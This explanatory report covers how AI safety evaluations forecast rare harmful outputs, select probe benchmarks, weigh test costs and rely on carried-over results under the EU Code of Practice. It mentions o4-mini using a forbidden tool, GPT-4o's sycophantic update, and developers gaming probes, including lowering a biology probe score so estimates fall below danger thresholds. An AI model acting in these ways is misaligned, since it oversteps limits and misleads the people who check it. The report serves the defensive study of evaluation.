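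Clean results are good evidence against common failures. After auditing eight sets of tests, Kaur concluded that the tests are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This inference also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If users send kinds of requests that the test doesn't include, even a clean result from a huge test could be misleading.

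A well-aimed attack can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack gets harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, since (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 of them. But even an attack with a high success rate provides no evidence if it works equally well on both models.

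### Forecasting from the tail of one model's outputs

Researchers can sometimes forecast a failure that no test has yet produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random. A prompt that the model refuses once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance, called the prompt's elicitation probability, shows how close the model came to failing even when every answer was safe.

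The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

On this scale, a straight line means that −log₁₀ *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ *p* falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and is forecast to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

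| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

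Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

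The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less compute than sampling many answers. A model can give the same information in other words, so the probability of one sentence may greatly understate the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In cases where no evaluation prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

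The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in 100 million. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would contain about 100. If the evaluation has no prompts of that kind, its ten highest scores come from other kinds, and extending the line gives little information about the dangerous ones.

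Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. They point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on common inputs can succeed. Estimates from a score matrix have the same limit.

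Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method.

Other methods make the failure more common and then calculate how rare it was originally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and corrects for the steering, a technique called importance sampling. ALE reverses the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's output probabilities, measures the failure where it is frequent, and calculates the original rate from that. Both methods can need far fewer trials than waiting for failures to occur naturally, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous.

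All of these methods need access to the model and a way to recognise the failure in its answers. OpenAI could have used them on the GPT-4o update only after deciding to measure sycophancy.

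## Deciding which evaluations to run and which to infer

A tester who can afford to run only a few benchmarks on a new model has to choose which ones. The chosen benchmarks are the probe set, and the tester infers the other scores from their results. A probe set that works well for ordinary scores can be a poor choice for safety, where the harm from one missed failure may far outweigh the cost of running all the tests.

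### Choosing probes one at a time

The May BenchPress matrix has 133 benchmarks, which allow about 321 million different sets of five. Trying them all would take too long, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their probe set greedily, adding the most useful benchmark at each step:

1. Add one candidate benchmark to the probes chosen so far.
2. For each model, hide every score except those on the probes, and predict the hidden ones.
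3. Calculate the median error across all the models' scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the one that gives the lowest error.

They ran this search on all 133 benchmarks, then on a list of 25 cheap ones.

| Candidates | First five probes | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| Cheap benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

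Codeforces is a rating from programming contests, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. MATH-500 and AIME 2026 are sets of math problems.

Other sets do about as well. The researchers tried all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks, and the best had an error of 4.47 points, only 0.08 points lower. It replaced MATH-500 and AIME 2026 with a customer-service test and a different set of mathematics problems.

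Both errors in the table are too low because the researchers counted each probe's own score as a prediction with zero error. With 84 models and five probes, up to 420 of the 2,604 errors (16%) could be automatic zeros. If all 420 were, only about 40% of the real predictions would be within 3.93 points, instead of half. The true share of automatic zeros is smaller because some models lack scores on some of the probes.

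A more serious problem is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes and measured the error on the same scores, so some of the five probes may suit these 84 models by luck. They accept that the result does not show how well the same probes would work elsewhere, and they advise repeating the search for each new version of the matrix.

The best probes also depend on the purpose. In a search for the probes that best preserve the order of models at least five points apart, the first five were GPQA Diamond, Codeforces, and one test each of web research, reading, and finding items on a screen. Only two of these are in the set chosen to predict scores accurately.

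### Information gain and coverage

A tester can also use the correlations between benchmarks to choose probes, without repeating the predictions at every step. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares several rules for this, two of which measure information gain. The entropy rule adds the benchmark that the current probes predict worst. The mutual information rule adds one that the current probes predict poorly but the remaining benchmarks predict well.

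Facility location, which Smola recommends, measures coverage instead. It is named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. The rule takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any probe and chooses the probes that maximize the sum of these correlations.

Suppose a table has ten programming tests, ten mathematics tests and one refusal test. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.9, programming and mathematics tests correlate at 0.6, and the refusal test correlates with everything else at 0.1. If the first probe is a programming test, its total is

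1 + 9 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 15.2

A mathematics test would score equally well, but the refusal test would score only 3.0. For the second probe, a mathematics test would add 0.4 for itself and 0.3 for each of the nine others, 3.1 in total. The refusal test would add only 0.9, because it improves only its own coverage. Facility location therefore chooses a mathematics test.

The entropy rule would select the refusal test second, because the programming probe explains only 1% of its variance, compared with 36% of the variance in a mathematics test. The mutual information rule would not select it, because none of the remaining tests predicts it well.

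Smola tried the rules on 11 score tables, using some of the models to choose probes and then predicting the scores of the others. The table gives results for five probes on four of those 11. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Score table | Facility location | Mutual information | Entropy | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
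| MMLU, 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Tests of text-embedding models | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, early version | 0.053 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across the 11 tables, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. Random probes did nearly as well on the tables with few missing scores, where almost any five benchmarks reveal the general factor.

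On the early BenchPress data, no rule significantly beat random choice. If the estimated correlations had been exact, one rule closely related to facility location would have scored 0.756, but it actually scored −0.085. Too few models shared benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. By contrast, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their chosen probes clearly beat random ones, but they did not test the probes on models that had not been used to choose them. Smola also used a smaller matrix and a different prediction method, so the two results do not directly conflict.

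An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended choosing probes by mutual information, and Saha and colleagues did so for MatrixFormer. On the combined leaderboards, MatrixFormer's error fell from 0.76 standard deviations with five probes to 0.61 with 15. Comparing MatrixFormer with the older prediction method gave similar results when they chose probes by entropy or at random. Smola has since withdrawn the recommendation because mutual information's apparent advantage over entropy came from how rounding errors broke a tie at the first step.

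Accounting for the length of each evaluation can matter more than the choice of selection rule. With a budget of 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location scored 0.836 when selecting subjects by benefit per question and 0.373 when selecting them without regard to length.

### Why safety tests can be left uncovered

In the example with 21 tests, the two probes give a high average coverage of 0.87, but the refusal test's coverage is only 0.1. With a correlation that low, predicting the refusal score from the probes gives just 0.5% less error than guessing the average score. A tester who looked only at the average coverage would miss this.

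The BenchPress search favours common kinds of test because errors in one or two safety columns barely change the median. The researchers published several lists of ten probes, and none includes CyberGym or the OLMES safety tests.

Smola measured how well probes predict a group of tests that was omitted when choosing them. On the text-embedding tests and the combined leaderboards, the chosen probes predicted the omitted group no better than random probes did. When Smola chose probes to predict the omitted group's scores too, but still didn't allow its tests as probes, the result on the text-embedding tests rose from 0.668 to 0.707. This modest improvement requires scores on the omitted tests from some earlier models.

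For a new safety test with no scores at all, *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) offers a way to find similar benchmarks by comparing their prompts. It converts the prompts to embeddings and calculates how much of the space of possible prompts each benchmark covers. The similarity of benchmarks A and B is

(coverage of A + coverage of B − coverage of both together) / smaller coverage

If A covers 60 units, B covers 40 and the two together cover 70, they overlap by 30 units and their similarity is 30 / 40 = 0.75. But similar prompts do not guarantee similar scores. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and AdvBench scores belong to different factors, even though both benchmarks consist of harmful requests.

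The entropy rule would select an unusual safety test, but it would also select a test with meaningless scores. It is safer to make the important safety tests mandatory and let the method choose the other probes around them, which Smola's approach allows.

### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a dangerous-capability test costs $50,000. There is a 2% chance that it would reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and missing this would cause a loss of $100 million. If the developer would act on the result and prevent the whole loss, the test avoids an expected loss of

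0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

The expected loss from skipping the test is $2 million, which is 40 times the test's $50,000 cost, so the developer should run it. Skipping it saves money on average only if the chance of finding a crossed threshold is below 0.05% (1 in 2,000), which is the cost of the test divided by the $100 million loss.

| Input | Value in the example | Available from a score matrix? |
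|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $50,000 | No |
| Chance that the test reveals a crossed threshold | 2% | Partly |
| Loss if nobody notices | $100 million | No |
| Share of the loss that the result would prevent | All of it | No |

A score matrix can help with the second input if enough similar models have taken the test. The tester predicts the new model's score and uses past prediction errors to estimate the chance that the true score is above the threshold. But this method can't confirm that the chance is as low as the break-even value of 0.05%. If the top of a 95% interval just reaches the threshold, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the model has a 2.5% chance of having crossed it, which is 50 times the break-even value.

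A prediction further below the threshold would be more reassuring, but someone would still have to check how often errors are large enough to cross the threshold. By the 3 / *n* rule for rare failures, showing that such errors occur less than once in 2,000 cases takes about 6,000 independent predictions without one. The May BenchPress matrix has 2,604 scores in total and may have as few as eight for CyberGym.

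A cheaper partial test may not change the decision. If a $5,000 sample would catch 80% of the crossed thresholds that the full test would find, there is still a 0.4% chance of missing one. The expected loss from that is $400,000, far more than the extra $45,000 for the full test.

A test may not be worth running when mistakes cost less. If the same $50,000 test would help a company choose a programming assistant, and has a 2% chance of preventing a $500,000 mistake, it would save $10,000 on average. That is less than the test costs, so the company should rely on an estimate.

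The decision also depends on who would bear the loss. If the developer would pay only $1 million of the $100 million and the public would bear the rest, the test would save the developer $20,000 on average, which is less than the test costs. A developer considering only its own finances would skip a test that is clearly worthwhile for society, which is a reason for outside rules about which tests to run.

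### Rules that let one result stand in for another

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, already allows some results to carry over from one model to another. The code is voluntary, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

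Companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models for the most serious risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has already proven the model to be comparably safe, or it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The code calls such models "similarly safe or safer". According to a personal wiki page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison is with a model that already complies with the code. The two must have comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only the developer knows enough about these characteristics, so the exception mainly helps companies comparing their own models. If a model qualifies, developers also don't have to publish a summary of the model's safety framework and risk report, according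 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the Opus result for Sonnet.

When a company wants to infer a smaller model's results, its own results for a larger model are a stronger basis than a public score table, because it knows how it built both models. This inference works best for dangerous capabilities, since a smaller model trained in the same way will rarely be more capable. It is less reliable for behaviour. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini used a forbidden tool more often than the larger o3 did.

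Developers have used simple measurements in their frameworks to decide when to do extensive testing. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when automated tests showed that a model was ahead of the last one assessed by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

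Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses automated tests as a first screen, with "deep dives" to check the results. Companies revise these documents often, so the current triggers may differ.

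Under a trigger of this kind, a developer relies on an older safety result until the new model is different enough to require a new evaluation. This is reasonable for risks that grow with capability, but a model's behaviour can change without any gain in capability, as GPT-4o's did in its April 2025 update.

A safety conclusion can depend heavily on how capable the models are, as it did in METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

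A conclusion that depends on limited capability can become false when a stronger model comes out. Inferred capability scores can help show when the conclusion should be reviewed, but they provide little evidence that a more capable model would behave safely.

### Training to the probes

Developers who know which benchmarks are the probes can train their models specifically for them. Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.9 with another test, and scores on that test have a standard deviation of 15 points. If extra training raises a model's probe score by one standard deviation but doesn't affect the other test, the estimate for that test will be 0.9 standard deviations, or 13.5 points, too high.

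If half of the developers do this, regardless of how capable their models are, the correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.8. Estimates then become less accurate for every model in the table, including models whose developers didn't do this.

The harm depends on what the probes measure. Inflated scores on science and programming probes would make a model appear more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a developer could train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a refusal probe, which would make the model appear safer on other refusal tests too. A developer could also lower a model's score on a known biology probe, so that the estimates for other biology tests fall below a danger threshold.

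Smola tested part of this problem by inflating some models' scores on one benchmark. In the most severe version, 30% of the models gained a fifth of the score range, and facility location never chose the inflated benchmark among its first five probes. But the method could avoid that benchmark because Smola inflated the scores before choosing the probes, whereas a developer who reads a published list of probes would inflate the scores after the probes were chosen.

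One defence is to choose probes at random for each new model and keep them secret until the developer has finished training. On MMLU this would reduce accuracy only slightly, since five random subjects scored 0.890 in Smola's comparison and the five chosen by facility location scored 0.919. Random selection would be a bad idea for safety tests that nothing else predicts, because it could leave them out.

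Testers can also run a few of the tests whose scores they inferred, without warning the developer. Suppose they infer 40 scores, and eight are badly wrong because the developer concentrated on the probes. If the testers choose five of the 40 tests at random and run them, they have a 69% chance of including at least one of the eight.

### Sorting evaluations into run, sample and infer

The following procedure combines these considerations:

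1. Write down what decision depends on the result and what score would change it. Divide the cost of the test by the loss from a wrong decision to get the break-even chance.
2. Run the full test if the break-even chance is too small to check against past prediction errors. This will usually include dangerous-capability tests on a leading model. Give the model enough tools and attempts, and switch off its safeguards, because a weak test can miss the danger just as an estimate can.
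3. Run tests of refusal, honesty and other safety behaviour on every new model and every major update, because capability scores predict these poorly. If the model has already taken a test with similar prompts and the same scorer, a sample of the second test may be enough.
4. Run an important test in full if only a few models have taken it. Estimates for such tests are less accurate, and each new result improves the estimates for later models.
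5. Run a random sample of the questions when an estimate is close to a limit and the test is large. A few hundred questions can give a much narrower range than BenchPress's 27-point intervals. A sample is not enough if the concern is a rare failure.
6. Infer ordinary capability scores when the model has many known scores and many similar models have taken the test. Dangerous-capability scores can also be inferred for models far below the level of concern. Label every estimate and give its error range, so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.
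7. Run a few of the inferred tests at random to check the estimates, and repeat the whole set from time to time. Choose the probes again when developers change their training methods, because nobody yet knows how quickly a probe set goes out of date.
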